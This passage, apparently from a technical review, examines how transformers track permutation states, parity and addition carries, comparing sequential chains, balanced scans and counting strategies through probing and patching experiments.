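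The researchers could also push a model towards either algorithm. If they first trained it to predict only the parity, it became parity-associative, even when it was a pretrained Pythia model that would otherwise have become associative. To make models associative, they first trained them to predict the next word in artificial documents whose "words" were the six permutations in S3. Each document mixed a few topics, and each topic favoured certain permutations. Models trained this way always became associative. A second set of topics gave the same result, while documents of random permutations had no effect, so the structure of the documents seems to matter, not just the extra training.

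Training on short sequences first didn't favour either algorithm. Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 permutations of each sequence, then the first 25, then 50, then all 100. Two models learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one. After the 25-permutation stage, all five were perfect at that length, but only the two that would become associative could already handle 50.

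### What else would produce an exponential profile?

Li and colleagues call the signatures necessary but not sufficient for a scan, so a model that has them might be doing something else.

A layer might combine more than two blocks, since a model with several heads can fetch several blocks in the same layer. If each layer merges k blocks, the readable share grows as k^l/T, which is also exponential. A hundred elements would take seven layers with k = 2, five with k = 3 and four with k = 4. Growth can also be slower than doubling. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, one round of merging takes four layers, so the reach grows by a factor of only about 1.19 per layer. Estimating the growth rate would help separate these cases, though a 12-layer model provides few data points for the estimate.

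The main patching experiment also changes only a₀, so it can locate the block that contains a₀ at each layer but gives little information about how the model groups the other elements. In a balanced tree of eight elements, a₀ belongs first to a₀a₁, then to a₀a₁a₂a₃, and then to the whole product. Five of the 429 possible groupings put a₀ in exactly these blocks, because a₄ to a₇ can be bracketed in five ways. If every layer did one round of pairwise merging, timing would distinguish the balanced grouping from the other four, because only (a₄a₅)(a₆a₇) would be ready after two layers. But a 12-layer model has more layers than a balanced tree needs, so a slower grouping of the last four elements could still be ready in time. Changing a₄ and following it in the same way would be an easy check.

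Some of the additional experiments cover the other positions. Li and colleagues set the activations at a single position to zero and measured the damage to the final answer. Every position mattered in the first layers, but in deeper layers the positions that mattered were further and further apart. This is strong evidence that the model gathers information from neighbouring positions into a few places, as a tree would.

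The attention patterns support the same conclusion, but less clearly. For three example inputs to an associative model, the researchers drew only the connections leading to the final position with an attention weight above 0.95. The drawings resemble a tree whose later layers reach further back, but with extra and crossing branches. The researchers suspect that several trees overlap, as they do in a scan.

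### Nobody probed for the segment products

The probes in this study targeted the state s_t and its parity. Both the chain and the scan produce the states, but only the scan produces segment products such as a₃a₄a₅a₆, which it stores at position 6 after two layers. Li and colleagues describe the scan as tracking state by building maps from initial to final states, but they didn't test whether such a map can be read out for any block in the middle of a sequence.

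A position could instead collect the permutations of a growing block without multiplying them, and leave the multiplication to a later layer. Four permutations of three objects make only 1,296 combinations, which isn't much to store in the hundreds of numbers that a model has at each position. Such a model could also have important positions that grow further apart and attention that resembles a tree. The state probes make this unlikely for blocks that start at a₀, because they find the finished product at the expected depth, but there is no such evidence for blocks that start later.

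The missing test would be simple to run with probes trained at each position and layer to read the product of the last k permutations, for different values of k. If the model uses a scan, the largest readable k should double from layer to layer, even far from the start of the sequence. In S3, a segment product has six possible values, as does the state, so the kind of probe that reads states would also work for segment products. Researchers could then patch in a different segment product and check whether the final state changes as the multiplication table requires.

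There is good evidence that trained transformers merge permutations in a tree-like way, but weaker evidence that they merge them in balanced pairs. Later papers don't always distinguish the two claims. For instance, *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) lists associative scans among the strategies that transformers learn, citing Li and colleagues.

### Evidence from later models

Several later experiments provide an indirect check by measuring how far small transformers can track a state. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), models with a few layers learn to compose elements of finite groups, and the part of the sequence they track correctly levels off at a length set by the number of layers. Both the chain and the scan imply such a limit, but at different lengths.

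Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained transformers on sequences of 100 elements, with four layers in their main configuration. After five million updates, one model trained on S4, the permutations of four objects, tracked the exact state with at least 75% accuracy only through the first nine elements. Beyond that, it tracked only the parity. With four layers and one combination per layer, a chain would reach five elements and a scan sixteen, so the model got further than that chain but fell well short of the scan. These models had a third as many layers as Pythia-160M and started from random weights, so they don't contradict the results of Li and colleagues, but they suggest that training doesn't reliably find a scan even when the network has enough layers for a short one.

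*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports a similar shortfall on S5. Its two- and six-layer transformers got at most 14.4% of length-40 strings completely right, although that length was within the training range. A six-round scan would cover 64 elements, enough for these strings. The transformers are baselines for a rival method that the paper promotes, so a better-tuned model might do better, but the failure is consistent with the low scores of the six- and seven-layer networks that Liu and colleagues trained on S5.

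Another question is whether a model has learned one procedure for all lengths. A scan reuses most of the merges that produce the state at position 20 when it computes the state at position 40. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) trains transformers to compose permutations from S5 and finds signs that they learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length. The target in that task is the product of the whole sequence, whereas Li and colleagues trained their models on every prefix at once. Both findings may be right, because training on every prefix more strongly encourages a model to share intermediate products between lengths.

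The cut-offs that Li and colleagues measured don't resolve this. Seven rounds of doubling cover 128 elements, so a model that learned only the rounds it needed for its training length of 100 would fail soon after that length. So would a model with a separate solution for each length. The failure largely goes away when the scan is part of the architecture. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) describes a model that has the scan built in and learns how to merge two blocks. On S5, it kept its error low on sequences much longer than those in training, and it did better than GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a more recurrent design.

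## Does the grouping matter when a model tracks only part of the state?

Some models that lose track of the exact permutation still get its parity right, so they are tracking part of the state. Every grouping leads to the same answer when a model tracks the full state, but when it tracks only part, one grouping may provide enough information to find the answer while another does not.

Suppose five cups stand in a row and we only want to know where cup 1 ends up. Take the four permutations from the first example, 42315, 12534, 21345 and 12354, where each digit gives the new place of the cup in that position. If we apply them from left to right, cup 1 moves from place 1 to place 4 and then to place 3, where the last two permutations leave it. At each step we only have to remember the cup's current place, which has five possible values, whereas the whole row has 120 possible arrangements.

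When we work in halves, the first half combines to 32514, which sends cup 1 to place 3. The second half combines to 21354, which would send cup 1 from place 1 to place 2. But the cup starts the second half in place 3, so we need to know where 21354 sends a cup from there. It leaves the cup in place 3. The permutation 23145 would also send a cup from place 1 to place 2, but it sends a cup from place 3 to place 1. If we record only where each half would send cup 1 from place 1, we can't tell these two second halves apart, although they put the ball in different places.

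Anyone who works on the second half without waiting for the first doesn't know which place the cup is in when that half begins, so they have to record what happens to all five places, which is the full permutation. Following a single cup saves memory only in blocks that begin at the start of the sequence, where the cup's place is known.

We can find the parity of a product of permutations with any grouping, because the parity of the whole depends only on the parities of its parts. For example, an even first half and an odd second half make an odd whole, whatever the two permutations are.

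### Which summaries can be merged?

A subgroup is a set of operations that is closed under combining and undoing. The 24 permutations that leave cup 1 in its place form a subgroup H. For any permutation q, the right coset Hq contains every permutation made by applying a member of H and then q. All 24 members of Hq send cup 1 to the same place, so H has five right cosets, one for each place.

If we apply another permutation x, every member of Hq moves to the same new coset, H(qx). This holds for any subgroup H, so a left-to-right computation can track the coset without tracking the full state. Zhang and Li also prove the converse. If one can always update a summary of the state using only the summary and the next element, then the states that share a summary form a right coset of some subgroup.

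Merging blocks also requires the permutations with the same summary as doing nothing to form a normal subgroup. Suppose the summary of a combined block depends only on the summaries of its two parts, and let n be a permutation with the same summary as doing nothing. Then applying g, then n, then undoing g must also have that summary, because applying g and undoing it does nothing. A subgroup is normal if it passes this test for every g. The cup-1 subgroup fails. Let n swap places 2 and 3, and let g swap places 1 and 2. On its own, n leaves cup 1 in place, but g moves the cup to place 2, n moves it to place 3, and undoing g leaves it there.

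For a normal subgroup N, the right coset Nq is the same set as the left coset qN, and we can multiply two cosets by multiplying any member of each. The cosets then form a smaller group, called the quotient. For example, the even permutations are a normal subgroup of S5, and the quotient of S5 by them has two elements, "even" and "odd". The distinction between normal and other subgroups only matters in non-commutative groups, because in a commutative group gng⁻¹ = n, so every subgroup is normal (*Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models*, 2025).

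Few partial summaries of the state can be merged. On S5, the parity is the only one. A5 has none because it is a simple group, which *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) defines as a group with no non-trivial normal subgroups. S4 has two, the parity and a finer summary with six classes of four states each. These classes combine in the same way as the permutations of three objects.

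The theorem applies to all the information a summary retains, taken together, so finding cosets of non-normal subgroups inside a network doesn't rule out merging. A record of where one of the five cups goes identifies only a coset, but the records for all five together give the full permutation. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) reports that a one-layer network trained to multiply permutations of five or six objects uses cosets to find the exact product.

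### Small transformers that track only a class

Applying a and b, then undoing a and then b, gives an element called a commutator. The commutators, which determine whether a group is solvable, generate a normal subgroup called the commutator subgroup. The quotient by this subgroup, the abelianization, retains exactly the facts about a product that don't depend on the order of its elements. Each class in the quotient contains f states, where f is the size of the commutator subgroup.

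On A4, the 12 even permutations of four objects, f is 4. Four objects can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and every even permutation rotates these three pairings by zero, one or two steps. The order of the rotations doesn't affect their total, so a model can find the total by counting, which narrows the 12 possible states to four.

In their main experiments, Zhang and Li drew the inputs uniformly from the whole group. They used four-layer transformers with about 3.2 million weights and a second configuration with three wider layers. They covered every non-commutative group with up to 12 elements, some larger ones with up to 125, and a commutative group as a control.

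On A4, one four-layer model identified the correct class 99.96% of the time over positions 17 to 100, but the exact state only 24.98% of the time. Its output probabilities were nearly even across the four members of the class. Linear probes could identify the class from the activations of such models, but could identify the member no better than chance.

Other groups gave the same result. In this table, D4 is the group of eight ways to turn or flip a square, and SL(2,3) is a group of 24 matrices. The last column gives the range over training runs.

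| Group | States | States per class, f | 1/f | Exact accuracy when the class is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | 8 | 2 | 50% | 49.95–50.05% |
| A4 | 12 | 4 | 25% | 25.00–25.02% |
| SL(2,3) | 24 | 8 | 12.5% | 12.45–12.49% |
| S4 | 24 | 12 | 8.33% | 8.30–8.36% |
| S5 | 120 | 60 | 1.67% | 1.65–1.66% |

Accuracy followed the size of the classes, not the number of classes or states. It differed between A4 and SL(2,3), which both have three classes, and between SL(2,3) and S4, which both have 24 states. On A5, where all 60 states are in a single class, the models did no better than chance. They tracked the commutative control, which has one state per class, almost perfectly.

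Training for longer didn't necessarily help. The S4 model that ended with an exact range of nine elements had trained on 1.28 billion sequences over five million updates, and its range never exceeded ten. Its accuracy on the finer summary with six classes stayed below 34.1%, about what a model would get by computing the parity and picking at random among the three remaining classes.

It isn't clear why training stops there. Zhang and Li found that the part of the learning signal that separates members of a class largely cancels out across examples. But altering the signal didn't increase the exact range, so they leave open whether the cancellation is the cause. A control experiment limits how far the theory of Marchetti and colleagues extends to transformers. In a group made of two independent parts, Zhang and Li matched the factors that set the order of learning in that theory. The transformers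 still learned the commutative part accurately but only the parity of the other.

### Neither grouping

A model that gets the abelianization right could be merging blocks, since the commutator subgroup is normal. It could also be ignoring the order of its inputs. To test this, Zhang and Li shuffled the elements before each position in 28 four-layer models on seven groups and compared the output probabilities with those for the original order. Within a model's exact range, shuffling changed the output. Beyond that range, the average difference was between 0.001 and 0.016 bits, on a scale where 1 bit means the two sets of probabilities don't overlap.

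The researchers also prove that the abelianization is all that an order-blind model can recover with certainty from three or more elements. Swapping two neighbouring elements changes the product by a commutator, so a model that gives the same output for both orders can't separate states within a class. It can still sometimes guess well on short sequences, because they have few possible orders. On S4, the best order-blind model gets about 41% of the states right after three elements, 12% after eight and 8.4% after 17. With uniform inputs, this accuracy approaches 1/f as the sequence gets longer, so the measured plateaus match the accuracy an order-blind model should reach.

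Beyond their exact range, then, most of these models seem to be counting rather than following either the sequential or the balanced grouping. Their classes come from normal subgroups, but this adds no evidence that the models merge blocks, because every subgroup that contains the commutator subgroup is normal. A model that ignores order would produce the same pattern without merging any blocks.

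A better test is a summary that depends on order but can still be merged, such as the finer one on S4. Zhang and Li found one three-layer model that learned this summary after training only on odd permutations. It got the class right almost every time through position 20 and 72% of the time at position 100, although its exact range was six. Of the 21 models in that experiment, four on other groups behaved similarly. Shuffling changed the outputs that identify these finer classes, so the models weren't just counting elements. But the six classes combine like the elements of S3, which a transformer can track with two rounds of counting, so even this case doesn't require a tree.

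### Recurrent networks follow the cups

Recurrent networks read a sequence one element at a time, so they can track cosets that can't be merged. Zhang and Li trained two common kinds, LSTMs and GRUs, with about as many weights as the transformers. On A5, all six runs in the main comparison went through a stage in which the network tracked the places of two of the five objects and got about a third of the states right. Two objects can be in 20 combinations of places, and each combination leaves three possible even permutations, so a guess among them is right a third of the time. About 97% of the wrong answers during these stages still put both objects in the right places. All six networks went on to track the full state almost exactly, although one later lost this ability.

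One LSTM trained on S5 learned to follow one object, then two, then three, and its accuracy levelled off near 1/24, 1/6 and 1/2 at those stages before it learned the exact state. It never tracked parity alone, which is the only partial summary of S5 that can be merged.

None of the standard transformers did anything similar. In 41 trained models on nine groups, Zhang and Li grouped the states that each model confused with one another, without specifying a subgroup in advance. This gave the abelianization in 38 models and fully separate states in the other three. They also checked five four-layer transformers on S5 every 50 updates, 7,430 checks in all, and found no stage based on a non-normal subgroup.

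Recurrent networks work from left to right by design, but the transformers' results don't have to mean that they merge blocks. The shuffling results provide a simpler explanation, which is that a model that ignores order can't follow a cup. Reading from left to right also isn't enough to produce these stages. The GRUs on A5 showed none of them at a higher learning rate. Mamba-2, which also carries a state forward, either got the abelianization right and guessed within the class or failed to learn even the class reliably. The only transformer that went through a non-normal stage had an extra connection that fed the last layer's output at each position into the next position, and it did so on S4 with only one of three random starting points.

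Patching shows a related difference. In the A5 networks, copying a few directions of the recurrent state from one sequence to another changed the tracked coset, and 90% to 99.9% of predictions over the next 50 positions followed the new one. In the transformers, the researchers replaced the activations at position 51 just before the last layer, and later predictions usually still followed the original class. This is weak evidence against a chain, because with one layer left, a chain could pass the new class on by only one position.

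### How far exact tracking reaches

The models respond to order within their exact range, so the grouping could still matter there. The table below compares some of these ranges with the reach of a chain and a scan that make one combination per layer.

| Group | Layers | Exact range | Chain | Scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL(2,3) | 4 | 3 (median) | 5 | 16 |
| A4 | 4 | 4 (median) | 5 | 16 |
| S4, five million updates | 4 | 9 | 5 | 16 |
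| D4, longer training or another design | 4 | 15–39 | 5 | 16 |
| D4, second configuration | 3 | 12–22 | 4 | 8 |

The ranges fall on both sides of the scan's limit, and two are shorter than a chain could reach. The D4 ranges are inflated because a range ends where accuracy drops below 75%, and a model that has only the class already gets 50% on D4, compared with 8% on S4. But this doesn't explain all the long ranges. Two A4 models trained for five million updates averaged about 42% and 38% over positions 17 to 69, well above the 25% that the class alone would give. By position 17, a four-layer scan no longer includes the first element, and with uniform inputs the product of the other 16 contains no information about the exact state. These models must either combine more than two blocks in a layer or use another method.

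Another method works for D4. If the only inputs are a quarter-turn and a flip, a turn's position and the number of turns before it determine how many flips came before it. Three parities are then enough to find the state: those of the number of turns, the number of flips, and the number of turns at even positions. For example, turn-flip-turn has the same effect as a single flip, while turn-turn-flip adds a half-turn. Both sequences have two turns and one flip, so only the third parity distinguishes them.

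Three-layer transformers trained on these inputs got more than 99.9% of the states right. Patching their activations changed the outputs as these counts predict, not as a stored prefix product would. When Zhang and Li added a "do nothing" input, which breaks the link between position and flips, the exact range fell to between 23 and 26. A model can therefore track an order-dependent state almost perfectly over 100 steps without computing the product in any grouping.

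### Larger models

The models that Li and colleagues studied tracked S3 and S5 for about 100 steps after roughly 18 million training sequences. The S4 model in the long training run saw about 70 times as many sequences but tracked only nine steps, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference. Li and colleagues' models also had more layers and about 50 times as many weights, and most had been pretrained on text.

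Zhang and Li also trained models with the Pythia-160M design on S3, starting from random weights and varying the number of layers. After 10,000 steps, the median position where accuracy first dropped below 98% was 6.5 with three layers, 9 with four, 15 with seven and 39 with twelve. From four layers to twelve, this position grew by about 20% per layer. That is close to the 19% expected if each round of merging takes four layers, but four medians from briefly trained models can't establish an exponential trend.

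Larger models' failures are more informative. Zhang and Li trained four more Pythia-160M models on S3, one of them from pretrained weights. One of the four learned parity first, and beyond its exact range it spread its probability evenly over the three states with the right parity. The other three looked associative. Beyond their exact range, such models could be confident and wrong, with only half of their probability on states of the right parity. A scan should fail this way, because it outputs a definite product that omits the earliest elements. Any other ordered computation that drops an element would fail the same way, but order-blind counting would not.

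## Is parity computed by a chain, a tree or a count?

Several of the models above still tracked the parity of a permutation after they had stopped tracking the permutation itself. If we write 1 for each odd permutation and 0 for each even one, that parity is the parity of the resulting string of bits.

Parity is commutative as well as associative, so we can combine the bits in any order. When we compose permutations, we can only merge neighbouring blocks, and eight elements have 36 blocks, counting single elements. For parity, a correct procedure can use the parity of any subset of the bits, and eight bits have 255 non-empty subsets. A binary tree can also pair bits that aren't neighbours, such as the first and the sixth, which raises the number of possible trees from 429 to 135,135.

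### Three procedures on one string

The string 10110110 has five ones, so its parity is 1. Here are three ways to find it:

| Procedure | Values along the way | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Running parity | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Pairwise parities | 1, 0, 1, 1, then 1, 0 | 1 |
| Count | 5 | 5 mod 2 = 1 |

The running parity follows the sequential grouping, and the pairwise parities follow the balanced one. Both use seven operations, each combining two bits. The count adds all eight bits in one operation and then takes the remainder after dividing by 2. Drawn as a tree, the count has a single internal node with eight branches, so an evaluator has no binary internal nodes to compare with a reference tree. The value at that node is 5, the sum of the bits rather than their parity.

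A probe can give the same result for a count as for a chain. Suppose a model has to output the parity at every position, and each position counts the ones up to that point. If there are three ones in the first four positions, the fourth position has a count of 3 and a parity of 1. A probe for running parities will find them at every position, although no position used the parity of the one before it. To tell the two procedures apart, researchers would have to change the parity the model computed at one position and check whether the later parities change too.

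### Counting with attention

An attention head computes a weighted average, not a sum. If a head at position t spreads its attention evenly over the first t bits, it gets the number of ones divided by t, which doesn't determine the parity. An average of 0.25 could come from two ones in eight bits or three ones in twelve.

The one-layer construction by Liu and colleagues solves this by adding an extra position before the start of the string to absorb some of the attention. For strings of up to T bits, a head at position t gives the extra position a weight of 2T − t and each of the t real positions up to that point a weight of 1. The weights always add up to 2T, so the head's output is always the count divided by 2T. With T = 8, the string above gives 5/16. The MLP then has to turn 0/16 into 0, 1/16 into 1, 2/16 into 0, and so on.

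The construction allows 8T hidden units for this zigzag, or 800 for strings of 100 bits. Units that compute a sine wave wouldn't need the extra width, because a sine repeats. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove that one layer with a fixed number of ordinary units can't compute parity for every length. Their proof uses average sensitivity, the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of a given length. For parity this is n, the length of the string, because every bit always matters. For a majority vote it is only about √n, because a single flip matters only when the vote is nearly tied. They show that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer can't grow much faster than √n.

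In theory, a transformer with two layers can compute parity for strings of any length. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs one that uses nine numbers at each position. The first layer computes the share of ones, and the MLP at each position checks whether the position's number equals the count of ones. With five ones, only the fifth position passes. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and another to even ones, so the difference between their outputs shows whether the count is odd. The position labels replace the lookup table, but they include the position divided by n, the length of the string, which isn't available to a model that reads from left to right until it reaches the end.

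Kozachinskiy and colleagues remove this requirement with a four-layer construction that works with causal attention. Its counting method works only when ones are fairly rare, so it divides the positions into several interleaved classes, counts the ones in each, and combines the parities of the classes in the final MLP. For example, if 10110110 is divided into two classes, the odd positions hold three ones and the even positions hold two, so the total is odd. No bracketing of the original string produces these class parities as intermediate values, because neither class is a contiguous block. The construction requires position labels that grow as the tenth power of the position, so the label at position 100 includes the number 10²⁰.

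### Why parity is hard to learn

These results concern whether suitable weights exist. Chiang and Cholak tried to train transformers with the same layers, heads and position labels as their construction, but none learned parity under any setting they tried.

In 2020, Michael Hahn proved that no transformer of fixed depth computes parity at all lengths if each head can read only one position. A count avoids this limit because it averages over many positions, but averaging weakens the effect of each symbol. As Chiang and Cholak describe Hahn's second result, changing one symbol in an input of length n changes the output of an ordinary transformer by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. In their own construction, the score that decides the answer is less than 2/n² away from zero for even n. At n = 100, the network gives the correct answer a probability of at most about 0.50005. It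 was still right on every string they tested, with lengths of up to 1,000.

Computing parity from an average also requires precision. In a string of 1,000 bits, 500 ones give an average of 0.500 and 501 ones give 0.501. A number with eight binary digits after the point has 256 possible values between 0 and 1, too few to distinguish 1,001 possible counts. Small errors in the weights cause the same problem. If the weight that computes the average is 1% too large, a count of 50 becomes 50.5, halfway between an even count and an odd one. When Chiang and Cholak varied this weight in their construction, the loss oscillated so quickly that gradient descent would have difficulty returning it to the correct value.

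The 1/n bound applies equally to checking whether a string starts with a 1, which transformers learn much more easily, so it can't fully explain why parity is hard. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difference to the number of input bits that affect the answer. They prove that in a sufficiently wide transformer that computes parity on long inputs, a tiny random change to the weights changes the output substantially. If the correct answers are +1 and −1, the average squared change is at least about 1, and a network that always outputs 0 has a squared error of 1. The correct weights therefore lie in a very narrow minimum of the loss, which gets narrower as inputs get longer. For a majority vote, the corresponding bound falls to zero. In their experiments, training on longer strings made the loss landscape steeper for parity but not noticeably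 for majority.

Recurrent networks don't have this difficulty, since they can carry a single bit forward and flip it when they read a 1. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that recurrent networks and transformers differ even before training. There are about 4.3 billion Boolean functions of five bits, and LSTMs with random weights computed parity more than 60,000 times as often as a random choice among these functions would. None of ten million transformers with random weights computed parity, though more than a hundred would have at the LSTMs' rate.

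A transformer that fits parity on short strings may still fail on longer ones. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) describes a theorem that guarantees transformers generalize to longer strings on tasks definable in a particular logic with counting, which include majority but not parity. The theorem doesn't rule out such generalization for parity, because the logic may not cover every task where it occurs.

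Liu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to compute parity with more than 99% accuracy on strings of 100 bits. One likely reason for their success is that they gave their networks the correct parity at every position, while Chiang and Cholak gave theirs one label per string. The parity of the first two or three bits is easy to learn, and training may be able to build on it to learn the parity of longer prefixes. Liu and colleagues' transformers still learned parity when the researchers hid labels at random, but this left some of the short prefixes labelled. Chiang and Cholak's networks were also small, with only 16 numbers at each position.

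### Which procedure do trained models use?

The best evidence for counting is still that Liu and colleagues' networks made more mistakes when the number of ones was unusual. The training strings had 40 bits, so the usual number was about 20. A chain or tree of two-bit parities should not fail this way, because each step only needs the right answer for 00, 01, 10 and 11, all of which are common in training.

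The networks also did worse with too few ones than with too many. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because a low count usually occurs early in a training string but could occur near the end of a test string. Randomly shifting the position labels during training improved accuracy on low counts considerably. This makes sense if the networks' heads compute a plain average, without the correction in the proof, because the MLP then needs the position as well as the average to work out the count.

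These errors don't show that the network keeps one count over the whole string. A network that counted within several subsets and then combined their parities would also have trouble with unusual numbers of ones. Liu and colleagues present counting as a hypothesis and support it with behavioural evidence. The parity heads that Li and colleagues found are also consistent with counting, but we can't tell from attention weights alone what a model does with the information it gathers. Shuffling the inputs, which was informative for permutations, is less useful here because the correct answer stays the same under all three procedures.

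Probing for the count would be a more direct test. Researchers could also patch the output of the averaging heads from a string with 21 ones into a string with 18 ones. If the model counts, this should change its answer from even to odd, while a patch from a string with 22 ones should leave it even. Without such evidence, counting is the best-supported explanation for these networks but not an established mechanism. Other models may compute parity differently, since the architecture and the labels affect which procedures training can find.

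### Trees in the output

If a model writes out the running parity after each bit, each new value depends on only two bits, the previous parity and the next input. Hahn and Rofin find that this removes the sharpness problem. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) uses their result to explain why writing out steps helps with parity, even though a transformer can in principle compute it without them.

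The written steps can also form a balanced tree. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, study a harder version of the problem, in which the answer is the parity of k of the d input bits and the model has to learn which k. With d = 64 and k = 32, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ subsets. The parities of any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all strings, so the parity of 31 of the 32 correct bits predicts the answer no better than chance. Kim and Suzuki prove that learning from the final answer alone can take a very large number of training steps, although the proof assumes worst-case small errors in the gradients.

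They then add labels for the intermediate parities, arranged as a complete binary tree. For 32 relevant bits, the model writes 16 parities of pairs, then 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. A 0 bit is written as +1 and a 1 bit as −1, so the parity of two bits is their product. A one-layer transformer computes each node by averaging two earlier values, which amounts to counting the −1s, and then applying a fixed function that maps an average of 0 to −1 and an average of +1 or −1 to +1.

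If training supplies the correct earlier values at each step, a single large update is enough to learn the task. This is because a node's label multiplied by its two correct inputs equals 1 on every example, while its product with an unrelated pair averages about zero, so the update raises the attention weights on the correct pair. This intuition doesn't require the tree to be balanced, since each running parity in a chain also depends on only two earlier values.

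Balance matters more when the model has to train on its own intermediate results. In a balanced tree over k bits, errors then pass through log₂ k levels. For 32 bits, that is five levels, compared with 31 steps in a chain. Kim and Suzuki prove that log₂ k updates are enough in this case, with each update solving one level. Their method needs extra unlabelled strings to detect levels that aren't yet producing useful values, and it blocks everything that depends on those levels.

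Their experiments with 64-bit strings are consistent with this. For k = 32, the model trained only on final answers learned nothing, even with several layers. Models that received the correct earlier values or used the blocking method solved the task. A model trained on the tree without either aid improved on the intermediate parities but never predicted the final answer better than chance.

This is strong evidence that a transformer can learn a balanced grouping when the labels specify it, but it is no evidence that transformers prefer one. The researchers chose the tree and fixed the MLP to handle two bits at a time, which rules out a count over all 32. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) uses a chain for the same problem, where a legal solution takes the relevant bits one at a time in order of position. The tree in that title is the set of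 possible next steps, not a grouping of the bits.

Labels for intermediate steps don't guarantee that a more flexible model will use them. Liu and colleagues point out that a transformer trained to write running parities could learn the same parallel shortcut as before, without using the parities it has already written. To steer their model towards the step-by-step solution, they also biased its attention towards recent positions.

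## How do transformers handle carries in multi-digit addition?

Like parity, the carry in a long addition is always 0 or 1 and may depend on every column so far. But each column either sets the carry to 0 or 1, regardless of its previous value, or leaves it unchanged, whereas each 1 in a bit string flips the parity.

If two digits sum to 8 or less, the next column gets no carry, whatever came in. If they sum to 10 or more, the next column always gets one. If they sum to exactly 9, the column passes on what it receives, because 9 + 0 produces no carry and 9 + 1 does. Each digit pair is therefore a function from the incoming carry to the outgoing one:

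| Sum of the pair | Carry out if 0 comes in | Carry out if 1 comes in | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | U |
| 10 to 18 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

U stands for "uncertain". To combine two neighbouring columns, we keep the symbol of the higher one unless it is U, in which case we take the symbol of the lower one. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, call this rule TriAdd:

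TriAdd(X, Y) = Y if X = U, and X otherwise

TriAdd is function composition, so it is associative. Any grouping gives a row of columns the symbol of its highest column that isn't U, or U if every column is U. The order of the columns still matters, since TriAdd(1, 0) is 1 and TriAdd(0, 1) is 0.

### 555 + 448 from either end

The digit pairs of 555 + 448 sum to 9, 9 and 13, which gives the symbols U, U and 1. The schoolbook method starts at the units, where 5 + 8 produces a carry. That carry propagates through the tens and hundreds, giving 1003. In symbols, this is TriAdd(U, TriAdd(U, 1)), and every carry is 1.

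We can also combine the two high columns first. TriAdd(U, U) is U, and TriAdd(U, 1) is then 1, the same result. The intermediate value U is a segment product, the function that returns whatever carry comes in. It never occurs in the schoolbook chain, which starts with no carry into the units and so holds a definite 0 or 1 after each column.

Written numbers start with the high digits. After reading "555+44", a transformer could already combine the two high columns, but it can't determine their carry until it reads the last digit. Combining the columns in reading order therefore leads to the grouping that needs U.

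Carry-lookahead circuits in computer hardware work out whether each group of columns produces, stops or passes on a carry before the carry from the lower columns arrives. Such a circuit can merge neighbouring groups, as in the scan, to find every carry in about log₂ n rounds instead of n.

### Looking the carry up

A transformer may not need to combine the columns. The carry into a column depends only on the nearest lower digit pair that doesn't sum to 9. The carry is 1 if that pair exists and sums to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. To find the first digit of 1003, the transformer would skip two pairs that sum to 9 and check 5 + 8.

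An attention head can find the carry into a position in one step if an earlier layer has marked the digit pairs that sum to 9. The head has to put nearly all its attention on the closest less significant pair that isn't marked, much as it would find the latest write to a Krohn–Rhodes memory unit. So the number of layers doesn't have to grow with the length of the numbers. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* cites a construction with a fixed number of layers that adds numbers of any length, even though each head reads only one position. Hahn's theorem shows that no such network can compute parity.

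In a random sum, working out a carry rarely requires checking many columns. Ten of the hundred possible digit pairs sum to 9, so the next lower pair settles the carry 90% of the time, and the next two settle it 99% of the time. A network that uses only the next one or two columns will therefore do well on random examples, and training on such examples does little to teach it to handle longer cascades.

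The way a model handles carries also depends on the order in which it writes the answer's digits. If it writes the units first, it can carry column by column as in the schoolbook method, using each written digit to work out the next. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) gives the example of a column whose digits sum to 9. If the answer digit there is 0, a carry came in and must pass to the next column, and if it is 9, no carry came in. A model that writes the highest digit first has to resolve the whole chain of carries before it writes anything.

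### A one-layer model with a short window

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with three attention heads, trained on five-digit sums. They concluded that the model computes each answer digit largely separately. For a digit in the middle of the answer, one head adds the pair of digits in that column. A second head determines whether the pair one column to the right produces a carry, sums to 9, or does neither, and the third determines whether the pair two columns to the right produces a carry. The MLP would then have to combine 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 cases, but the researchers didn't test this step.

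The model could solve 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry passes through one column whose digits sum to 9, but could not reliably solve 445 + 555 = 1000, where it passes through two such columns. We would expect this from a window of two columns.

The error rate also fits this window. A model with exactly this window would get about 1.35% of random five-digit sums wrong, and a one-layer model of the same design that Quirke and colleagues later trained failed on 12,621 of a million questions, or 1.26%. Their example of a wrong answer, 0901 for 555 + 446, doesn't fit, because it would come from a window of only one column, and a model with that window would fail on about 17% of random sums.

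### Forty-six small models

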